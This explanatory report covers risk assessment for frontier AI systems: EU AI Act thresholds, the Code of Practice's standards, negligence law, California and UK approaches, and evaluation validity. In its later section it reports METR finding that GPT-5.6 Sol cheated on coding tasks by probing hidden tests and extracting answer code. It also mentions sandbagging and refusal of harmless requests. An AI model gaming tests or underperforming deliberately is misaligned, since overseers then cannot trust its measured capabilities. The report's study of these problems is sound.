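# Best practice in risk assessment for frontier AI systems

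## What is being assessed, and against what

Risk assessment for frontier AI systems means establishing what harm the most capable AI systems could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether a developer may build, sell or use the system. The field is young. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) only listed practices, some already in use at a few companies and others still under discussion among researchers, without recommending any particular combination. Three years later, the European Union has a detailed written standard and a regulator that can impose fines, but much of the vocabulary is still unsettled, including the word "frontier".

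### Which systems count as frontier

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same system can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, translating and answering medical questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. "At or near" is imprecise, and rule-makers and researchers have dealt with it differently.

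The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for model providers on those whose models have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Taken literally, this definition would cover only the leading model and any that equal it. To make the definition usable, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), according to *Article 51*, the European Commission's official online text of the provision. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

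*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by time instead. A general-purpose model or system qualifies if its capabilities are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, defines it by capability alone, with no threshold for training compute or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also includes models that lead in a specialised domain, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), groups of agents, and robots that run on such models.

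These definitions classify some models differently. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above the EU's compute threshold. The compute used to train a model cannot decrease, so GPT-4 will stay above the threshold unless the threshold rises, but under the one-year rule it left the frontier long ago. A specialised protein-design model could count as frontier AI under Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition but under neither of the others. Anyone with the training records can check a compute figure before testing begins, but the figure is only a proxy for what the model can do. The one-year rule is more closely tied to capability, but it requires an agreed measure of performance, and one reasonable measure might put a model nine months behind while another puts it fifteen months behind.

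### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate those models' risks but does not specify how. The Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out how they can do so. The Code is voluntary and commits only its signatories, but the Act binds providers whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but the Code states that adherence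 is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Later that month, it sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists model safety and independent external evaluations among the subjects.

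### What assessors look at

The Code applies to models, meaning the trained networks. A system is a model together with the software, tools, filters and instructions around it. The distinction is not strict, because signatories must also consider the foreseeable software around a model and the computing power available when people use it. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors should examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never released.

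Capability is what a system can do with good prompting, the right tools and enough computing time. Propensity is what it tends to do. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in her street, even if she never opens one without permission. Samwald and colleagues list fourteen capabilities that can create risk, including offensive hacking, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Their separate list of propensities includes discriminatory bias and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the law. A dangerous capability matters even in a system with excellent propensities, because a user may intend harm.

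Reach is how widely a system is used or available, including its number of users, the volume of use, the products other firms build on it, and the copies in circulation. The same flaw can harm more people when a system has wider reach. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists the number of business and end users among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, so wide use can help qualify a model that falls below the compute threshold.

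A model evaluation tests a model's capabilities, propensities or effects, or its safeguards. Its results are used to judge how the model will behave over long periods of use, although the test is brief, covers few conditions and may be recognised by the model as a test. Evaluations range from sets of exam-style questions to red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, computing time or further training to draw out the most a model can do. A low score on a dangerous task can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did too little elicitation.

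### The steps, and who takes them

An assessment has six steps: identify the risks, analyse them, estimate them, decide whether they are acceptable, mitigate them, and monitor them. The Code has a cycle of four steps because it includes estimation in analysis and has monitoring run alongside the other steps.

A risk assessment begins with a list of risks, which under the Code always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. The company then has to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as one in which a criminal gang with little technical skill uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

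The company starts with facts that do not depend on the model, such as how often attackers break into hospital networks and what skills they need. It then tests whether the model can find and exploit the weak points in a replica of a hospital network. After that, it traces the path from capability to harm and works out which stages of an attack a criminal gang could already manage and which it could manage only with the model's help.

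Estimation turns all this into a probability and a severity. The Code gives companies wide latitude over the format. A company may report the single word "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages against a range of damage in euros. As a result, two companies with identical evidence could file estimates that nobody can compare.

The company decides whether the estimated risk is acceptable by comparing it with criteria it wrote down beforehand. These are normally tiers of capability, which must be measurable and must include at least one tier the model has not reached. The company also leaves a safety margin for error and later change. According to CSET, setting the criteria in advance is valuable because it prevents a company from quietly relaxing its risk tolerance as the release date approaches. However, the company still chooses that tolerance, and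 in mid-2025 CSET found that almost no developers had defined one.

If the risk is too high, the company cannot proceed as planned. It can hold the model back, restrict it to vetted customers, filter its inputs and outputs, or train it to refuse certain requests. The company then repeats the process, starting with risk identification. Once the model is on the market, the company monitors it through user reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and records of incidents and misuse. Signs of a problem can lead the company to repeat the full process.

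Developers do most of the assessment themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complains that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. The Code requires outside evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of the company, unless its model is no riskier than one whose risk already counts as acceptable or an early search has found nobody qualified. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders a larger role, with access to non-public information so that they can check the company's claims as well as test its models. They propose four levels of assurance for such audits and place the best current practice at the lowest.

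The third party is the public institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Signatories to the Code must take account of information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes where the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if a provider's answers are insufficient. But the decision to release begins with the developer. Under the Code, the AI Office receives a report on the model before it goes on the market, and none of the steps above requires official approval before release.

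### Three comparisons in one word

A company that announces a favourable assessment may have compared its system with a fixed limit or with another system, or it may have compared only its methods with those of other companies. People call all three comparisons "assessments", but a favourable result means something different in each case.

With a fixed limit, a model's result does not depend on how other models perform. If the limit is that no model may enable an unskilled person to shut down a hospital, every model on the market could fail, or every model could pass. The hard part is choosing and justifying the limit.

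Comparing one system with another shows how they differ, but not how dangerous either one is. The Code allows such comparisons in some places. A company can skip some of the work if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", one whose risk already counts as acceptable. It also need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model when the stronger one is free. Under either rule, a model can pass the comparison and still be too dangerous if the model it was compared with was too dangerous to begin with.

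Comparing methods checks the assessor's diligence. "Best practice" in the Code is this kind of standard, because it refers to what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. A company that uses the best methods available may still find that its model is over the limit, and a careless company may have a harmless model but no way of knowing it. The same release can therefore receive three different verdicts: the developer tested as well as anyone in the industry, the model is slightly safer than its main rival, and both models are over the limit.

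Suppose one AI system, Alder, is at the frontier and has a billion users, while another, Birch, is a year behind and has fifty thousand. Birch has been on the market for twelve months, its evaluations found no dangerous capabilities, and its developer knows of no serious incidents. What does Birch's record show about Alder?

Birch's clean record may well be some evidence about Alder. If the two systems share a design, a training method and a set of safeguards, a fault common to both had a year to surface in Birch. But the year between them may have brought a capability that makes some harm possible, in which case Birch could not have caused that harm whatever its users asked of it. Alder also has twenty thousand times as many users. Even if the systems were equally capable, a harm that befalls one user in a million each year would occur about once in twenty years among Birch's users and about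 a thousand times a year among Alder's. It also matters how hard Birch's developer looked for harms. Birch is still only just a frontier system under the one-year rule, but that does not settle how much its record should count. That depends on how far the differences in capability and number of users each weaken the inference from Birch to Alder.

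## Best practice, state of the art and reasonable care

If Birch's developer ran every test that its competitors run, and ran them well, it could truthfully claim to have assessed Birch as carefully as anyone in the industry. The companies, independent experts and a court might still disagree about whether that was careful enough. The Code bases one of its standards on the companies' opinion and another on the forefront of research. Courts in negligence cases apply a standard of reasonable care, which is the care a sensible person would take given what could go wrong.

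### The Code's terms

Best practice in the Code depends on what providers accept at a given time, so it is a matter of opinion within a small group of companies. Samwald and colleagues do not say how many companies have to agree, or whether a provider that has not signed the Code counts.

State of the art is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice". A method can be state of the art before any company adopts it. For example, if a university group publishes a better way to detect when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, that method may be state of the art while every provider still uses an older one.

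"Appropriate" is a looser term. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. A company may meet this standard with best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

The Code applies these terms to different duties. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art for model evaluations, risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm) and risk estimation. The framework setting out how a company manages risk must also be at least state of the art, as must the quick benchmarks it uses to show that a new model is no riskier than a safe reference model. Risk scenarios, the safety margin, monitoring after release and safety mitigations such as filters need only be appropriate.

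The Code judges mitigations partly by their results, because they have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Nobody can judge an evaluation by its result, since a low score may only reflect careless testing. It is therefore reasonable to be stricter about measuring a danger than about reducing it.

The gap between the two levels is also narrower than the definitions suggest. According to the Code's first recital, a statement of principle that guides interpretation of the rest, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Some simple tests can do that. If a model still fails elementary chemistry questions after a serious effort at elicitation, its developer does not need a costly laboratory study to conclude that the model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If the model answers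 most of the questions correctly, the developer needs the more advanced method, because a model can know textbook chemistry without being able to talk a beginner through a difficult synthesis.

Companies have to keep up as the forefront changes. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and a material improvement in evaluation methods can oblige them to revisit a model that is already on the market. They must also record why they chose a method, in case the AI Office asks. Under another recital, a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently counts as an advance in the state of the art.

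It makes more sense to read best practice and state of the art as resting on different grounds, so that one method can sometimes meet both standards. Providers' acceptance makes a method best practice, and evidence that nothing better exists makes it state of the art. Read literally, the definitions would require the state of the art to go beyond best practice. Suppose one company invents a test in January and by December all the others accept it as the best there is. The test would then be best practice, so it could no longer be state of the art. If no existing method went beyond it, a duty to use at least the state of the art would require a method that nobody has invented.

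### If every provider omits the same test

Defining best practice by what providers accept invites an obvious objection. Suppose every company tests its models one copy at a time, and none looks at what several hundred copies do when they work together for a week. The objection then runs as follows:

1. A method is best practice if providers accept it as the best.
2. Every provider omits the test with many copies, and every provider accepts assessments without it as the best.
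3. An assessment without that test is therefore best practice.
4. A company can meet a duty to act appropriately by following best practice.
5. So a company can omit the test and meet its duty, even if the test would have exposed a serious danger.

The argument works only if providers believe, or at least maintain, that assessments are as good without the test. The fact that they all omit it is not enough, because they might admit that they ought to run it, just as many people who never back up their computers agree that backing up is best practice. Providers could plausibly maintain that the test adds nothing, since it costs money, may delay a release, and may produce a result that prevents the release altogether. A company that publicly calls the test best practice also raises the standard for itself as well as for its rivals.

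Following best practice is also not always enough. Under the Code's definition, an appropriate measure must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and best practice is only one way of achieving this. If testing single copies of a model cannot reveal what hundreds of copies do together, it is unsuitable for assessing that danger, however many companies accept it. The requirement is difficult to enforce in practice, because a company will point to its competitors, and the AI Office will have to explain why all of them are wrong.

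The requirement that evaluations be at least state of the art gives some further protection. If researchers outside the companies have already developed the test with many copies of a model, a provider cannot ignore it just because other providers do. The requirement does not help if nobody has developed the test, because the forefront of research then has the same gap as industry practice.

It is also hard to establish what providers accept, though their published safety policies are one guide. Twenty companies have promised such policies since the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published one by December 2025. Every policy studied for the first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds, so such thresholds are a plausible example of best practice. But the twelve companies differ from the Code's signatories,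 since they include Meta, which did not sign, and leave out Mistral AI, which did.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of the leading companies. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that the measurement of AI safety is still relatively immature. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests for dangerous capabilities and offers only a snapshot of current practice. This caution is justified because "best" ranks a method against the known alternatives, and in a young field all of them may be poor.

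### Custom in the courts

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when an easterly gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast by radio, and other tugs on the coast took shelter. Neither the *Montrose* nor the *Hooper* had a working receiver; their owner had not supplied any, and few tug owners did.

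In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new and available devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". He did not strictly need to go so far, because he found no settled custom about radios. One line of tugs carried them and the rest left the matter to their crews. American courts have nevertheless widely followed the principle that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question.

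The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* discusses a voluntary commitment, released by the White House and leading AI companies in September 2026, under which the companies will have outside auditors check their internal controls. It suggests that if something goes wrong, the audits will help courts tell negligence from a true accident or a blind spot in existing best practice. But under *Hooper*, a blind spot is not automatically an excuse, because the whole industry may have been negligent if the missing precaution was available and plainly worth taking.

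Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under it, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose the test with many copies costs $3 million, the model has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that will cause $1 billion of damage, and the test would catch the flaw half the time. Running the test then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million, so omitting it is negligent whether or not anybody else runs it. If the chance of the flaw is only 0.1%, the expected saving falls to $500,000 and the omission looks reasonable. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.1% chance for a kind of harm that has never happened, so although the formula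 clarifies what the two sides disagree about, it often won't resolve the disagreement.

American courts have traditionally treated medicine differently, usually letting the profession's own custom set the standard because judges and juries know too little to second-guess doctors. A famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington State. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under forty for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 people of that age, and a young woman lost much of her sight to it. The court held her doctors negligent for omitting a cheap and harmless pressure test, although they had followed custom. Critics replied that testing everybody would produce many false alarms, and that the judges had not considered the costs of these.

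AI developers could ask courts for the deference that doctors usually get, since few judges could design a test for hundreds of cooperating copies of a model. *Helling* suggests that courts can make mistakes when they overrule experts. But developers have a weaker claim to deference than doctors. Medicine is a large profession with its own training and licensing, and most doctors have no product to launch. In AI, a handful of companies decide what counts as accepted practice, and each would have to pay for any new test and might have to delay a release because of it.

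### What acceptance does show

The companies' acceptance of a method is still useful evidence. If several of them have run it on real models under release deadlines, it is feasible. A method that exists only in a journal article may need more staff, computing time or model access than any company can provide.

A company that may have to pay a large fine also needs to know before release which tests the AI Office will expect. Hand ruled in hindsight, deciding in 1932 what the tug owner should have done in 1928. A company can learn a good deal about what its competitors do, but it cannot easily predict which of several promising papers a regulator will later regard as the forefront of research.

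These are good reasons to treat accepted methods as a minimum, but not to excuse whatever the industry leaves out. If five companies run a test, a sixth can probably run it too. When no company runs a test, it may be impossible or just untried, and the omission is even weaker evidence about whether the test is needed. A single adopter can be enough to prove feasibility, as one line of tugs did by carrying radios.

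German law has separate terms for what practitioners accept and what is technically possible. In 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on whether the country's nuclear law was precise enough to govern the licensing of a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court distinguished three grades of technical standard.

| German standard | What the authority has to find out | Nearest equivalent in the Code |
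|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners consider right | Best practice, though only providers' opinions count |
| State of technology | What the most advanced methods can achieve, even if most practitioners have not adopted them | State of the art |
| State of science and technology | What the latest science considers necessary, even if nobody can yet do it | None for methods |

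Each standard on the scale is more demanding and harder to apply than the one below it. An authority can identify the generally recognised rules by asking practitioners, but the law will then lag behind technical progress. To apply the state of technology, the authority has to take sides in disputes between experts. Under the state of science and technology, which applies to nuclear plants, a plant gets no licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it. The court upheld this open-ended wording because it allowed safety requirements to keep pace with knowledge, whereas fixed statutory rules could have held them back. It also accepted that no standard can remove every conceivable risk.

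The Code has no equivalent of the nuclear standard for methods, but its rule on release can have a similar effect. Suppose the best available evaluations cannot show whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability. A developer that uses them has met its duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but it still must not release the model unless its safety margin covers their weaknesses. This protection is weaker than the nuclear one because the developer applies its own criteria, while a nuclear operator must satisfy a licensing authority.

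### Deciding what the state of the art is

Even if experts outside the companies should have a say, somebody has to settle their disagreements, and neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) proposes a procedure. The memo, published in April, is by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy think tank. One of its authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code, but the memo has no official standing.

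On their account, scientific discussion among a wide range of experts establishes the state of the art, and the companies' practice alone cannot. Anyone may advance it, including a company, a university or a civil society group, provided that the evidence is sound. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) gives peer review, independent reproduction and structured surveys of expert opinion as ways to establish this. The memo then sets three criteria, for which its authors draw on earlier EU law:

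- **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the method now. Its inventor may hold back some details if publishing them would create a security problem or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality.** The method must offer a good balance between effectiveness and burden. Where the risk is high or uncertain, a more demanding method may be justified even at greater cost.
- **Verifiability.** Independent people must be able to check the claims made for the method. Its documentation must be transparent and any test results reproducible.

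The tug radios of 1928 would have done well on all three. Owners could buy them, they cost little compared with a barge of coal, and anyone could check whether a receiver picked up the forecast.

The proposed process begins with monitoring for gaps in current risk management, such as a new danger that has no good test. Companies and outside researchers then develop methods to fill the gaps and share their evidence with the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office decides whether a method meets the criteria and announces the result. If a claim is contested, it can call on the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act.

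The memo recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to assess the state of the art, open secure channels for submitting evidence, give the Scientific Panel a formal role, and regularly consult existing expert networks. It also recommends a public register of current state-of-the-art measures, with sensitive details available only to some readers. Providers currently learn what the standard is partly through a taskforce of signatories, but the wider research community would need something like the register.

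A register would ease much of the worry about predictability, because a company could look up what the AI Office expected. It might also create a new version of the custom problem, in which companies run every test on the register and stop there, even if they have reason to suspect a danger that no registered test covers. The Code's requirement that evaluations include open-ended testing would help, because it obliges companies to look for behaviour nobody has anticipated.

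Another difficulty is that peer review and independent reproduction can take months or years, while developers release new models every few months. The AI Office could give a method provisional status on weaker evidence, but then companies might spend heavily on tests that turn out to be useless. There is also some tension between the criteria, because a company can meet the availability criterion while keeping part of its method secret, which makes verification harder. Giving vetted experts access to the secret parts would ease this, if the experts do not depend on the company for work.

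### Applying the criteria to an uplift study

A human uplift study, one of the model evaluation methods the Code lists, shows how the criteria might work in practice. In the earlier example, a gang wants to break into a hospital's network. The developer recruits sixty people with ordinary computer skills and gives each two weeks to get into a replica of the network. It randomly assigns thirty to use the model and the internet, and the other thirty to use only the internet. Suppose fifteen of the people with the model succeed, compared with six of those without it.

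The method is available, since it is an ordinary randomised trial and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford sixty participants. The company can publish the design without revealing how the successful participants got in.

Whether the study is proportionate depends on what the developer already knows. If an automated test has shown that the model can break into the replica by itself, the study adds little, because a gang could tell the model to do it. If the model fails that test, the study may be the only way to find out whether the model gives a novice enough help to succeed. A method that is state of the art for one model could therefore be a waste of time for another, so a register would have to describe each method and record when it is worth using.

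Verifiability is less straightforward, because outsiders who repeat the study should not expect the same numbers. They can inspect the recruitment, random assignment and scoring, and they can repeat the study if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. The success rates are 50% with the model and 20% without it, a difference of 30 percentage points, but with such small groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 53 points. Another competent team might well find a difference of 15 points. For a study like this, a result is reproducible if repeated studies agree within their margins of error.

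On these criteria, the study has a good claim to be state of the art for a model that cannot carry out the attack alone. The claim would weaken if someone found a quicker test that accurately predicted the results of uplift studies.

### California and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

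The phrase in SB 53 resembles the Code's definition of best practice, since both refer to agreement within the industry, but the duties differ. SB 53 requires a developer to explain what it does with such practices, which does not oblige it to run any particular test. A developer with an undemanding framework can comply if it describes the framework truthfully and keeps to it. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

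*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the lighter approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can verify their claims. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models.

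They also note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. A framework that only promises to follow industry best practice would be nearly useless to an outsider, whereas one that lists the developer's tests would help show what the industry does and where one company does more than the others. If a developer omitted a test and serious harm followed, a rival's published framework could help prove in a negligence case that the test was feasible, much as the one line of tugs with radios did. SB 53 could therefore make it easier to hold developers to a standard of reasonable care, even though it does not impose one.

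The AI Security Institute, a UK public body, is trying to influence best practice without legislation. The UK government's 2023 paper only listed practices, whereas the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out which new practices and controls it considers most urgent. The institute believes that rapid progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially as some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. It plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements.

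Best practice here means what developers ought to adopt, whereas in the Code it means what they already accept. If the institute is right that existing practices have fallen behind, a developer could follow best practice in the Code's sense but not in the institute's. The institute's research could also supply the independent evidence that Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to use. In October 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of protein-design models that anyone can download. It found the safeguard effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if somebody trains the model further. A developer that relied on the safeguard would have to take that weakness into account, whatever its competitors thought of the method.

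Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its access depends on their goodwill. A company that considers a proposed practice too expensive can refuse both to adopt it and to give the institute its next model. This gives the institute a reason to favour practices that companies will readily accept, even though it is better placed than most outsiders to know when those practices are inadequate.

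## What makes a single evaluation sound

A developer can pick the best test available and still run it badly. For a full risk assessment, such as the one before a release, the Code requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Appendix 3 also requires testers to draw out the model's full capabilities and check whether its safeguards withstand attack. The quick automated tests that companies run between full assessments need not meet these standards.

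An evaluation is an experiment, and *What Did We Actually Measure* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking two questions about any experiment: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does the measurement support? Suppose testers put a model in a replica of a hospital's network, and it copies the patient records in 12 of 20 attempts. They have measured how often the model reached some files in a replica. A regulator wants to know what criminals could do to real hospitals, and claims about that need much more evidence.

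### Internal validity

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting in which the testers ran it. The model might have achieved its 12 successes without any hacking skill, because the engineers who built the replica left a password in a text file or because the same exercise was in its training data. The result could also be partly luck, since with only 20 attempts, a success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If the next version of the model succeeds 9 times out of 20, that drop is not good evidence that it is safer.

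Samwald and colleagues list ways to show that an evaluation has internal validity. Testers can use large enough samples, report statistical significance, and rerun the test with different prompts and in different environments. They can keep test material out of the training data, partly by adding "canary strings", unique sequences of characters that let developers find and remove the files. If people grade the answers, testers can hide which model wrote each one or report how often the graders agree. Testers can also read step-by-step records of what the model did. This is tedious, but it may be the only way to discover that a model succeeded by, for example, finding a password in a text file rather than by using the skill being tested, because the score is the same either way.

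### One set of runs, three results

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

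METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

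| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on these runs as on the rest |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Passing the test is as good as doing the task |

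A model's measured time horizon can depend on how testers count runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It cheats in four, and of the other six, three succeed and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and shorter than it under the third.

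Discarding runs also leaves less data. Three successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 88%. METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. No task in the set takes a person much longer than a day, so that figure comes from extrapolating far beyond the tasks METR tested.

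More runs would narrow each interval but would not close the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, which comes from the scoring rule. The right rule depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model will do a day's work as instructed, cheating should count as failure. For a claim about capability, 11.3 hours may well be too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to finish the task without it. Discarding the runs with cheating is fair only if the model cheats as readily on tasks it could solve as on tasks it could not. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes failures and makes the estimate too high. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding holes in tests, which is a worrying skill but a different one from completing a seven-week software project.

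METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer might be able to change a model's score considerably without changing the model.

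### Refusals and single prompts

Testers can also accurately measure something other than what they intended. Such a test lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for language models. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, sampled and scored what they claimed to measure. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. A benchmark with "safety" in its name may therefore be a poor measure of safety, and a two-point difference between models' scores may be noise.

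Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, applies this concern to the company's own field. Its recommendations are based on experience and concern tests of propensity, not capability. One measure it criticizes is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but turn away people who need sympathy and directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, the same question can come from a student or an attacker. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying, "An appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". Anthropic wants developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. A model that refuses everything would then get the worst possible score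 on the first measure and the best on the second.

The paper also criticises single-prompt tests. In its example, reported by Business Standard, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

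Anthropic's published figures on conversations about suicide and self-harm show how much the format can matter. They give the percentage of cases in which each model responded appropriately.

| Model | Single messages | Longer conversations | Continuing real past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

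The three models were almost indistinguishable on single messages. In longer conversations, Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately about three times as often as Opus 4.5. The gap was wider when the models took over a real conversation partway through.

Part of the drop may be arithmetic. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn and the turns are independent, its chance of getting through 20 turns without one is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A model can therefore fail a third of long conversations without getting any worse as they go on. To find out whether it does get worse, evaluators need the failure rate at each turn, which they can't get from a single score for the whole conversation. The distinction makes little difference to the person in crisis, but the developer needs it to decide whether to improve the model's replies in general or its memory of what the user said earlier.

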